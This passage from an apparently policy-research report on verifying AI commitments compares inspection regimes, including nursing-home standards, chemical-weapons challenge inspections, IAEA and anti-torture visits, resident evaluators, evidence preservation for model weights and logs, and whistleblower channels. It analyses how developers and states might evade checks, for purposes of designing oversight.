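| Tennessee | 21 | one day | the second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| Wisconsin | 20 | about a month | both teams cited 8% of the violations |

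The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The Australian figure measures agreement on a home's overall score, while the American ones measure whether two teams cited the same violations, which is a harder test. The American study with simultaneous visits also found far more agreement than the other two. And with 500 standards, two teams can find the same problem but cite different standards for it. The Braithwaites accept this last point but reply that the home still gets inconsistent treatment. They also concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had flaws.

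Their observations of about 100 inspections suggest why more rules might make ratings less consistent. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of standards in mind. One said that inspectors used about 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Inspectors often decided first that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. They could record the same problem as either a minor lapse or a repeat violation, so the long list gave them more discretion.

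Managers also learned to focus on what was on the list. The Braithwaites warn that if inspectors count how many residents attend each activity, staff will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. One American administrator told them that paperwork could fool most inspectors on most standards. Effort moved from care to the records of care, much as an AI company might produce a neat report on a poor test.

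Consistent ratings can still be wrong. Australian inspections lasted 6.5 hours on average, and the Braithwaites say they consistently found problems near the surface but missed deeper ones. American inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines, and they often found mistakes in 10% or more of cases. Australian inspections missed such errors. Although the Braithwaites argue for broad standards, they recommended that Australia adopt some of these closer checks from the American checklist.

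The Australian results also may not last or apply elsewhere. The Braithwaites saw serious inconsistencies between states. Decades later, *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reported that inspectors had found 45 of Bupa's 72 Australian nursing homes failing health and safety standards. Australia had changed its system by then, so these failures don't show how well the 31 standards worked. Neither the Indian study nor the nursing home comparison measured displacement directly.

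### The Hiroshima questionnaire and the EU's open-ended duty

AI reviews already include examples of both approaches. The G7 countries' Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited developers to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code. The questionnaire's seven sections cover subjects such as identifying risks, information security, governance and ways to label AI-generated content.

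The questionnaire is less rigid than a checklist because companies answer in their own words. Readers can also compare companies' answers on the same subject. But every company knows the questions in advance and decides how much to reveal. A company can leave out its most worrying test result without giving a false answer if no question requires it to mention that result.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, which it defines broadly enough to cover serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer that discovers its model makes mass fraud much easier can't dismiss the problem just because no regulator asked about fraud.

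The EU code of practice adds a list to this duty. A company that follows the code must always examine the four named dangers and also look for others. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, but here the company makes the first judgement about which other risks are serious. It might spend six months testing for cyberattacks and one afternoon on all other risks.

Reviewers could make the open-ended part easier to check by requiring companies to record every risk they considered and rejected, and why. If five developers examined large-scale fraud and a sixth never mentioned it, reviewers would know to ask the sixth about it. The Hiroshima questionnaire could collect these records in a comparable form, but it is voluntary, so someone else would need the power to ask follow-up questions.

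### Definitions that researchers can step around

A ban has to define what it prohibits, and any definition leaves something out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

The treaty's restrictions on research would cover certain work related to machine learning, in which systems learn from data, and might later expand. Scher and colleagues warn that changes in how developers build AI could make the agreement less effective. A ban on machine learning alone could even encourage such changes. Methods that its definitions leave out, such as systems built from hand-written logic, are far behind at present, but a ban would give talented people a reason to work on them.

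Under a narrow definition this would be lawful substitution, like underground testing after 1963. Iraq's calutrons show that an old method can be good enough for someone who can't use the best one.

The treaty's stated aim is broader and covers research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, whatever the method. That wording would be much harder to evade, but also harder to apply. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices has probably helped AI developers, and may not know whether the work is now illegal. One answer is to let the treaty's technical body add methods to a list as they start to look dangerous, while the broad aim limits what it can add. The draft already lets its parties change the computing thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

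### The objection from legal certainty

People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. A broad duty backed by large fines makes that difficult, and a regulator could use it against companies it dislikes. This objection is serious in AI, where the US government restricted some of the most advanced models in June 2026 and has not published its framework for testing them. Companies may also avoid useful research for fear of breaching a vague duty.

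Detailed rules provide less certainty than they seem to, however. The American nursing homes had hundreds of precise rules and still couldn't predict which ones an inspector would cite. The people who had to follow the vague Australian standards generally understood them. The Braithwaites asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes soon after an inspection, and on average they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of the ratings. That agreement took work, since 93% of Australia's directors had attended a course on the standards. It also depended on inspectors and managers talking to each other, which is easier when they broadly trust each other.

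A review published by the UK government found little systematic evidence on how goals-based and rules-based regulation compare in practice. It also found that regulators rarely use either in a pure form. For example, they may add guidance to a broad goal, or a "safe harbour", a set of steps a company can take to be sure of complying.

The safest design for AI pledges is probably a broad duty combined with a list that regulators can update. Whether the list is a minimum or a maximum matters a great deal. If completing every item is enough to protect a company from penalties, the list is a maximum, and misconduct can move to whatever it omits. A minimum list would also require the company to deal with any other serious risk it knows about. A regulator could soften this requirement by fining companies immediately for neglecting a listed hazard but giving them notice and time to respond when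 the hazard is new. Companies would then know which failures could bring an immediate fine, and they would still be responsible for unlisted hazards.

Regulators can also limit abuse by giving reasons and allowing appeals. Australian inspectors used worksheets to list the evidence for and against each home under each of the 31 standards, and a review panel saw the worksheets if the home appealed. For a time, inspectors also had to justify every rating in their report to the home. These reports often ran to more than 50 pages, so from 1990 inspectors grouped their reasons under seven objectives and cut the reports to about ten pages. An AI auditor could keep its full notes for an appeal and publish a similarly short version that omits trade secrets.

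The EU AI Act has a comparable safeguard. The European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Appeals are harder to arrange between states. A company can take its regulator to court, but the United States and China have no court that both would trust to decide whether an inspector had gone too far. Each would probably insist on a narrower mandate from the start or a veto over new items on the list. A veto would protect against abuse, but a state already using an unlisted method could veto adding that method.

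## Inspections at short notice and of undeclared sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any place that another member controls, declared or not, and the inspected state has no veto. The rules for these "challenge inspections" are the most detailed attempt so far to get inspectors into places where a violator does not expect them.

### A challenge inspection step by step

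The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request names the state, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The accusing state can withhold the exact location at first, but the accused state must learn it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

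The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Those members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and it goes ahead if 11 members support it, abstain or are absent. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, concludes in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that a request would lead to an inspection almost automatically.

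Getting through the gate takes longer. The host can reject the boundary that the accuser drew around the site and propose a wider one, and the two sides can then argue about it for three days. For an undeclared site, the latest times are:

| Hours after the team lands | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours before | the host learns the location |
| 12 | the host starts to record vehicles leaving the site |
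| 24 | the host accepts the boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | the team reaches the site and takes over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | the team gets inside |
| about 192 | the team leaves, after up to 84 hours of inspection |

The host can have 120 hours between learning the location and letting anyone in. At most declared plants, inspectors can be inside about 27 hours after landing. A state can delay access by up to 81 more hours after landing if it keeps suspicious work at an undeclared site, even though the rule is meant to reach hidden sites.

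A five-day wait may be tolerable when inspecting for chemical weapons because they leave residues. Asada cites experts who thought modern instruments would find traces in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. Inspectors can also take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the boundary while they wait. They can search lorries that leave the site, but not people or private cars.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, the rules that let a host shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it shields is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part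 of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

A state may also limit access to comply with its constitution. In the United States, an inspector might need a warrant if a private owner refuses entry. Asada questions how well the treaty could stop a state from using this exception to hide a violation.

The inspectors deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The final report must assess how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

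### Why no state has asked for one

No member state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this as of July 2025. The director-general's statement of March 2026 describes letters and dialogue over Sudan and the death of Navalny, but no request to inspect.

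The threat of inspection has not stopped all cheating, so an absence of cheating can't explain the lack of requests. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that on 15 June 2026 the new government added facilities, munitions and storage sites that Assad's government had left out of Syria's declaration. The threat may have discouraged other states, but the lack of requests can't show that it did.

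The threat of an inspection also loses force if states rarely request one. Suppose other states suspect a violator half the time, request an inspection in 5% of those cases, and find proof in 60% of inspections. The violator's risk of being caught is then 1.5% (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6). Better instruments that found proof in 90% of inspections would increase this risk only to 2.25%. If states instead requested inspections in half of the cases where they suspected a violation, the risk would rise to 15%.

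Fear of retaliation is a more convincing explanation. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding chemical weapons, and Iran responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, though the treaty does not allow such refusals. As Asada points out, a retaliatory inspection request could have forced the United States either to admit inspectors it didn't want or to break the treaty.

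Greengarden suggests in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that several states could share the risk by making a joint request. Greengarden also expects the Council to block any retaliatory request as frivolous. That seems optimistic, because blocking takes 31 votes whoever makes the request. If a dozen friendly members could keep an American request from being blocked, Syria's friends and a few abstainers could do the same for a Syrian one.

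Accusers may also hesitate to request an inspection because they have to hand over the information behind their suspicion, which can expose an intelligence source, and because an inspection that finds nothing may make a guilty state look innocent. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France attacked three Syrian sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice and found no listed chemicals. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to bomb a building had enough to request an inspection of it. That is probably right, but the three governments may have feared that another inspection would clear Barzah again.

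Syria knew about the earlier inspections of Barzah in advance. It learned on 19 January 2017 that the first would take place ten days later, then postponed it because of security concerns. Inspectors arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice, and did not see every area.

Easier procedures are usually available. A state can ask another to clarify a concern within ten days, as five European governments did over Navalny. France sent another note about the request on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask again, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. The OPCW also sends teams to countries that invite them, such as Ukraine and the United Kingdom. But neither clarification requests nor invited visits get inspectors into a hidden site against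 the host's wishes.

The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more politically difficult it becomes to request one. Britain wanted these inspections to become fairly routine, partly to strengthen their deterrent effect. India objected that entering another's house should not be a casual activity. Many developing countries treat the procedure as a last resort, although the treaty only encourages states to try clarification first. The first request will now be a major diplomatic event, whatever the inspectors find.

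Governments have probably not requested inspections mainly because they fear retaliation and political damage, and milder procedures make it easy to avoid both. They don't seem to expect an inspection soon, since many haven't finished preparations that are mostly paperwork. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for inspection teams.

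### Seventy-five missing cylinders

A visit to Syria in January 2026 shows how much inspectors can lose through a delay, even when the host cooperates. In August 2025, inspectors learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW thought the cylinders might count as chemical weapons and advised the new authorities to keep them where they were. Both sides agreed to postpone the visit for security reasons.

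The inspectors reached the base on 27 January. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors went to the scrapyard on 29 January and saw parts that might have come from the cylinders.

If that account is right, the cylinders stayed at the base for about four months after the experts spoke, and were removed 34 days before the inspectors arrived. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which was still going on in May, according to the OPCW. No one has shown that anybody meant to deceive the inspectors, and it is plausible that a scrap dealer was responsible and didn't know what the cylinders were. But the inspectors could no longer count the cylinders or test their contents.

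The inspectors took eight samples from the large empty containers at the base. Elsewhere in Syria, samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents, so some evidence had survived years of neglect. A guard, a camera or numbered seals on the cylinders might have preserved the rest. Poor security kept the inspectors away from the base in 2025, but they could have asked the Syrian authorities for weekly dated photographs of the cylinders.

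### North Korea and the IAEA's special inspections

OPCW staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves, but the IAEA can ask for a special inspection when it decides that a state's information is not enough for it to do its job. It has rarely done so, and the best-known case ended badly.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden stores of nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. Scher and colleagues cite the case as an example of how the IAEA uses intelligence from its member states.

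The IAEA asked to inspect the two sites in February 1993. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze plutonium production but put off access to the two sites for years. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

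The IAEA detected the problem without entering either site, and the refusal strengthened its suspicion, but the penalty for refusing was ineffective. A violator facing a short-notice inspection can either be exposed or refuse, so the inspection deters violations only if the consequences of refusing are about as serious as those of being caught. For an AI pledge, reviewers could treat a refusal as a breach and publish it immediately.

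### Inspections without an accusation

States could avoid much of the political trouble if an inspection implied no accusation. In 1989, Britain proposed "ad hoc" chemical weapons inspections that would not require an alleged breach. Developing countries rejected the idea because these inspections looked too much like challenge inspections and would have brought more inspectors to their factories.

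A 1986 agreement among European states on military exercises required a state that wanted to inspect another's military activities to have doubts about compliance and give reasons. By 1994 the agreement required neither, which Asada attributes to how routine the requests had become. The Chemical Weapons Convention would need a formal amendment to drop such requirements. Asada suggests that two friendly members could help overcome the reluctance to use challenge inspections by holding one over a minor technical question.

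The simplest way to choose sites without accusing anyone is to select them at random, using a published method such as a lottery. The host then has no reason to feel insulted and no accuser to retaliate against. But a lottery makes no use of tips, and finding small hidden chip sites this way could take thousands of visits a year, as Parshall's figures showed. Random selection works better within a known group of sites, such as the data centres of a company that has agreed to visits.

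A second design gives inspectors a standing right to visit. Under a 1987 European convention, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee tells a government that it intends to visit the country, and can then enter any prison, police station or other place where the authorities hold people, without naming it beforehand. Committee members can talk to detainees in private. A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious disorder. A UN protocol that took effect in 2006 created a similar international body and requires each member to set up a national one.

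Every member of these agreements receives visits, so a visit does not imply wrongdoing. The international bodies also keep their reports confidential unless the government agrees to publication, although they can speak publicly if it refuses to cooperate. Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to admit inspectors, but it also weakens the threat of bad publicity. Authorities can still block visits despite the right of entry. In 2022 the UN body suspended a visit to Australia after the states of New South Wales and Queensland obstructed it, and never completed the visit.

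The best evidence on whether such visits work comes from Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which compared 16 countries over 30 years. Visits by independent monitors were associated with less torture, especially when monitors came unannounced and interviewed detainees privately. But how police treated people in the first hours and days after arrest mattered most. Torture was less common where police used only official places of detention, told families about the arrest, and let detainees see a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers ranked second and monitoring third. Bodies that handled complaints had no measurable effect.

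These are correlations across a small number of countries, and the national bodies under the UN protocol were still new when the study ended. The ranking still makes sense, because a monitor may visit a police station once a year, while a rule about lawyers applies to every arrest. The rule against unofficial detention also directly counters displacement, because it bars police from keeping suspects away from monitors in unlisted buildings. An AI developer could adopt an equivalent rule by allowing large training runs only at sites on a register that reviewers hold.

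In the third design, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that measurements of unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, because no state may be willing to accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. Syria, which had Russia's support, is an example. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Their study covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, but the published summary came out of a two-day event and gives no figures for challenge inspections.

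Their figures support continuous monitoring as the first layer of a review regime. International inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, the data that trigger an inspection might come from power grids, chip exports and cloud computing services, and could point to undeclared sites as well as declared ones.

False alarms would be the main difficulty. If monitors checked 1,000 data centres once a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each time, they would trigger 365 pointless inspections a year. A phone call or a look at the power records could settle most of these alarms, so an alarm should probably lead first to a quick check that the site's owner can't delay. A developer that knew the exact trigger could stay just below it, which is a reason to keep some random visits.

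### Who could block an inspection under the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues based the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the voting rule. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Article X of the draft requires the treaty's own Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. That council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory or an ally's.

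| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object | goes ahead only if the whole Council agrees |
| Does the accused state vote? | no | yes, if it is on the Council |
| Time until access | up to 120 hours after the host learns the location | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Searches of people leaving | no | yes |
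| Limit on the number of inspections | none | 20 a year in each country |

The draft is much stricter once the Council has agreed. It cuts the wait to a fifth and lets officials search people at the gate, so an employee couldn't simply walk out with a hard drive. But both the inspected party and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and the limit of 20 leaves little room for automatic triggers or random visits.

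The veto would matter most for a secret project in one of the two leading countries, which is the case the treaty exists for. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies. As a last resort, the draft also lets states sabotage or attack a dangerous project. That could repeat what happened at Barzah, where governments launched missiles instead of asking for an inspection.

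A treaty with only two members couldn't copy the rule that neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, because nobody would be left to vote. The Council could add other countries, or the treaty could let each side make a few inspections a year without anyone's approval. The second option is closer to how the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. It would also suit a treaty with few members, since two countries that can inspect each other have a similar interest in restraint.

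Sites in countries outside the treaty are harder to inspect. If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a facility in a non-member country, it has to take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. If the host country still refuses, the member only has to show that it tried. An AI agreement with the same rule would make such countries attractive places to rent chips, so a stricter agreement might bar members' companies from training models anywhere that won't admit inspectors.

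### Evaluators who stay

Inspectors who already work at a site don't have to request access, fly in or argue about the site's boundaries. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China provide auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations.

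Regulators in other industries already keep inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. Resident inspectors are there on days when nobody expects a visit, so an AI developer can't simply wait for them to leave. They also learn what normal work looks like, which should help them notice changes, such as half of a safety team no longer coming to meetings.

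Resident inspectors are most useful against misconduct timed to avoid inspections and least useful against misconduct moved to another site. The Americans who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk could not monitor other factories. A resident evaluator at an AI company would therefore need access to the company's full list of projects, including those in rented space or run by contractors, and the right to visit any of them the same day.

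Staffing would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under review has a reason not to upset it. Barring evaluators from taking a job there for a few years would help, but it would make recruitment even harder. Moving evaluators between companies would also limit friendships, but they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful. The OPCW loses experience in a similar way because most of its inspectors have to leave after seven years.

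### What an inspector could establish

Inspectors can easily see chips, cables and power meters, but the most important information about an AI project is usually in its files and its employees' memories. An inspector would therefore learn different things at a data centre than at an office.

| Question | What the inspector could check | What would stay uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips are here? | a count, with electronic replies from a random sample | whether the company has more elsewhere |
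| Are the chips training a model or serving customers? | network connections, power use and a sample of jobs | small training runs and new methods |
| Did a declared training run stay within its limit? | logs, and a rerun of part of the job | whether the logs are complete |
| Did staff carry out the promised safety tests? | dated results, the version tested and separate interviews | whether the tests were any good |
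| Did managers know about a danger? | messages and records of meetings | conversations that nobody wrote down |

The second row is more practical than it may look. According to Scher and colleagues, with 2025 methods, chips that train a large model must exchange far more data with one another than chips that answer customers' questions. An inspector who finds only slow connections between servers can therefore largely rule out large-scale training. Fast connections prove much less, because a company may have installed them for lawful training.

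For most company pledges, offices are probably better places to inspect than server halls. A skipped safety test leaves no trace in a server hall, but if the test was run, the office should have a test plan, a results file and someone who remembers running it. A surprise visit also gives employees less time to agree on a story.

### Shielding model weights and code

An AI company's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training code. A company or state is unlikely to admit inspectors who could copy them.

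Most of the managed-access measures for chemical plants have an equivalent in AI. Inspectors could leave their phones and laptops outside and use equipment that both sides have checked. Company staff could type the commands while inspectors watch, with the code covered. Both sides could agree on a program that runs on the company's own computers and answers only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a training run passed 10^26 operations, just as a chemical test can be set to reveal only whether a listed substance is present. The inspectors would need to check that the company had not altered the program.

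A digital fingerprint would let inspectors confirm that a file hasn't changed without reading it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size, and changing even one number in the file changes the string. If a developer deposits the fingerprint of the model it tested, an inspector can later check whether the model in use has the same one. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model's weights. But a match shows only that the two files are identical, so inspectors still need evidence of what the tests found.

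Random choice also limits how much the host has to show. Suppose a data centre has 40 server rooms, four of which run a forbidden job, and inspectors may enter ten rooms chosen at random. The chance that they miss all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so they have about a 70% chance of entering at least one. If the job fits in a single room, the chance of entering it falls to 25%. Inspectors should announce each room only when they are ready to walk in, or the host could stop the job first.

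Hosts may not accept any form of access to some military data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. If the available methods still couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This rule is useful because a host that kept a site too secret to verify would lose the use of its chips there.

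### How quickly digital evidence disappears

Chemical inspectors can wait a few days because a contaminated vessel is hard to clean. Digital evidence is more like chlorine, which Greengarden notes disperses quickly and leaves little to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A developer with a connection of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second could send the whole model abroad in 160 seconds. The draft AI treaty allows 24 hours, which is long enough to send it 540 times.

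If a developer has encrypted a file, it can make the file unreadable almost at once by destroying the key, however large the file is. Moving hardware takes longer. A site with 1,000 chips has about 125 servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, which a crew with lorries could probably clear in a day or two. With a 24-hour limit, inspectors might therefore find a large data centre's chips still in place, but not the files that show what the chips were doing.

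Searching people and vehicles doesn't stop data from leaving by cable. The host could record how much data leaves the site without showing anyone the contents, much as it records departing lorries under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A sudden transfer of 2 terabytes would stand out at a quiet office, but it might not at a data centre that serves millions of customers.

No inspection team can arrive within 160 seconds, so developers would have to preserve the evidence before anyone asks for it. A developer could deposit a fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. Reviewers could then detect logs that were falsified later, but not logs that were falsified on the day. The developer could still delete logs, but reviewers could count the missing hours against it, as with other gaps in the records, and treat any deletion after notice of an inspection as a separate breach.

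Someone still has to tell inspectors where to look. In Aleppo, they knew that 75 cylinders were missing only because people who had worked for the old government had told them how many there should be.

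## Protected channels for insiders

The weapons experts who told inspectors about the base near Aleppo knew how many cylinders it should have held, which no camera at the gate could have shown. Insiders may also see misconduct move. If a developer stops a training run at an inspected data centre and restarts it on a contractor's chips, the data centre's power meter records only a drop in load, but the engineer who restarts the run knows where it went.

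Violators can avoid a monitor once they know where it is, as party agents in Ghana apparently did when they drove on to the next registration centre. Insiders are harder to avoid because nobody knows which of them will speak. Moving misconduct also tends to create more insiders. If it moves to a contractor, for example, someone there has to set up the job and someone in finance has to pay for it.

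A protected channel lets insiders tell reviewers what they know without losing their jobs, savings or freedom. It depends on an insider deciding to speak, unlike an interview, which an inspector begins.

### The chance that somebody speaks

The chance of a report follows the same formula as the chance of a slip in interviews. If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 30 people and a 5% chance each, that is about 79%, so the violator is likely to be reported even though each person will very probably keep quiet. But colleagues don't decide independently, and a violator can choose whom to involve.

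| What changes | Chance of at least one report |
| --- | --- |
| nothing: 30 people, 5% each | 79% |
| loyalty: managers pick people with only a 1% chance each | 26% |
| fear: a 50% chance that everyone is too frightened to speak, and otherwise 10% each | 48% |
| secrecy between teams: only six of the 30 know enough to recognise a breach | 26% |

In the fear row, the average person still has a 5% chance of reporting, but the chance that anyone reports falls because one dismissal or threat can silence everybody at once. A violator that combines loyalty with secrecy, so that six people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting, cuts the risk of a report to 6%.

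Insiders may also wait for one another. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone in a group wants somebody to act but would rather it were somebody else. If r is the cost of speaking divided by what each person would gain from seeing the violation stopped, then:

chance that nobody speaks = r^(n/(n − 1))

If the harm an insider suffers by speaking is 20% of what that insider gains when someone speaks (r = 0.2), the chance that at least one of two insiders speaks is 96%. With 30 insiders, the chance falls to 81%, because each relies on the other 29 to speak. Halving the harm raises it to 91%. Reviewers may therefore gain more from making it safer to speak than from knowing that a project is large.

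Baker and colleagues doubt that incentives could overcome a determined effort to divide up knowledge and select for loyalty. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would be another person who might reveal the violation.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

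The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons work, much of it through an outwardly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had about 30,000 employees. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

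In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders with his account and sent experts to four sites in January 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

The programme ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik, a senior scientist, exposed it, though intelligence agencies may have had earlier sources that they never disclosed. If each of its 30,000 employees had independently had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 95%. But most employees knew only their own part, the security services watched them, and the treaty had no inspectors to receive a report. The case is evidence both that one well-placed person can expose what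 satellites could not and that a frightened workforce can keep a very large secret.

### Tips and rewards in corporate fraud

Evidence from companies is more systematic. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, reported in 2024 on 1,921 cases of fraud within organisations. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. About half of the tips came from employees.

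Employees seem to matter less in the largest scandals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at big American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, still more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Neither count includes undiscovered frauds, so neither shows how likely an insider is to report a given fraud.

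Money probably makes insiders more willing to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the 2010 study, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Employees also risked their jobs by speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having to accept very different duties.

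The SEC can pay an informant 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. In the 2023 financial year, it awarded about $600 million to 68 people. Baker and colleagues conclude that tips contributed to at least about $2 billion in fines, which assumes that every award was paid at the maximum rate of 30%. At 10%, the total would be $6 billion. Some of the fines may date from before 2023, since awards often come years after a case.

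Large awards could mean only that informants helped the SEC win cases, without any fall in fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found in 2022 that accounting fraud became less likely at companies newly exposed to the award programme. This suggests that the programme deters fraud, though nobody can count undetected fraud.

This model transfers poorly to AI pledges because it pays insiders a share of a fine, and a breach of the White House accord carries none. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, much less than many AI researchers have at stake in company shares. A fund that paid fixed awards would work better, and the companies that signed a pledge could pay into it in advance.

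### The parts of a channel

A channel can fail at any of several points, so a reviewer has to check all of them.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may report | safety staff on the payroll | anyone who works on or tests the models, including contractors and former staff |
| What counts | a proven breach of the law | a reasonable belief that the company has broken a pledge or created a serious danger |
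| Who receives it | the employee's manager | a choice between an internal office and an outside body |
| Confidentiality | a promise of discretion | few people know the name, and nothing published points to it |
| Protection | a right to sue after dismissal | also a ban on silencing agreements and on taking back shares |
| Reward | none | payment once reviewers confirm the report |
| Investigation | the recipient may ignore the report | a deadline and the power to demand records |
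| Feedback | none | regular updates, and a right to go elsewhere if nothing happens |

A low standard of proof helps against secrecy between teams. In the earlier example, 24 of the 30 people knew too little to recognise a breach. If each still had a 5% chance of reporting something odd, such as an unexplained invoice or a server that nobody would discuss, reviewers would receive two or more such reports 34% of the time. They might then be able to piece together a breach that no single employee could have.

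An internal office that receives reports can fix an honest mistake within days, but it can also warn managers who want to destroy evidence. The employee is usually the best judge of which is more likely, so a channel should not require employees to report internally before they report externally.

People without a channel they trust may go public instead. In September 2026 an AI researcher resigned publicly from Anthropic and warned of existential risk, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A public resignation can reach millions of people, but the researcher can do it only once and can no longer see what the company does next. An employee who reports confidentially can stay and notice if the misconduct moves.

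### Reprisals against groups that complained to the UN

The UN's special procedures are independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. Anyone can send them a complaint, and they may then write to the government concerned. The UN publishes their letters, which name the victims and organisations by default. The political scientists Christoph Steinert and Hannah Smidt tested whether governments retaliate against the groups involved.

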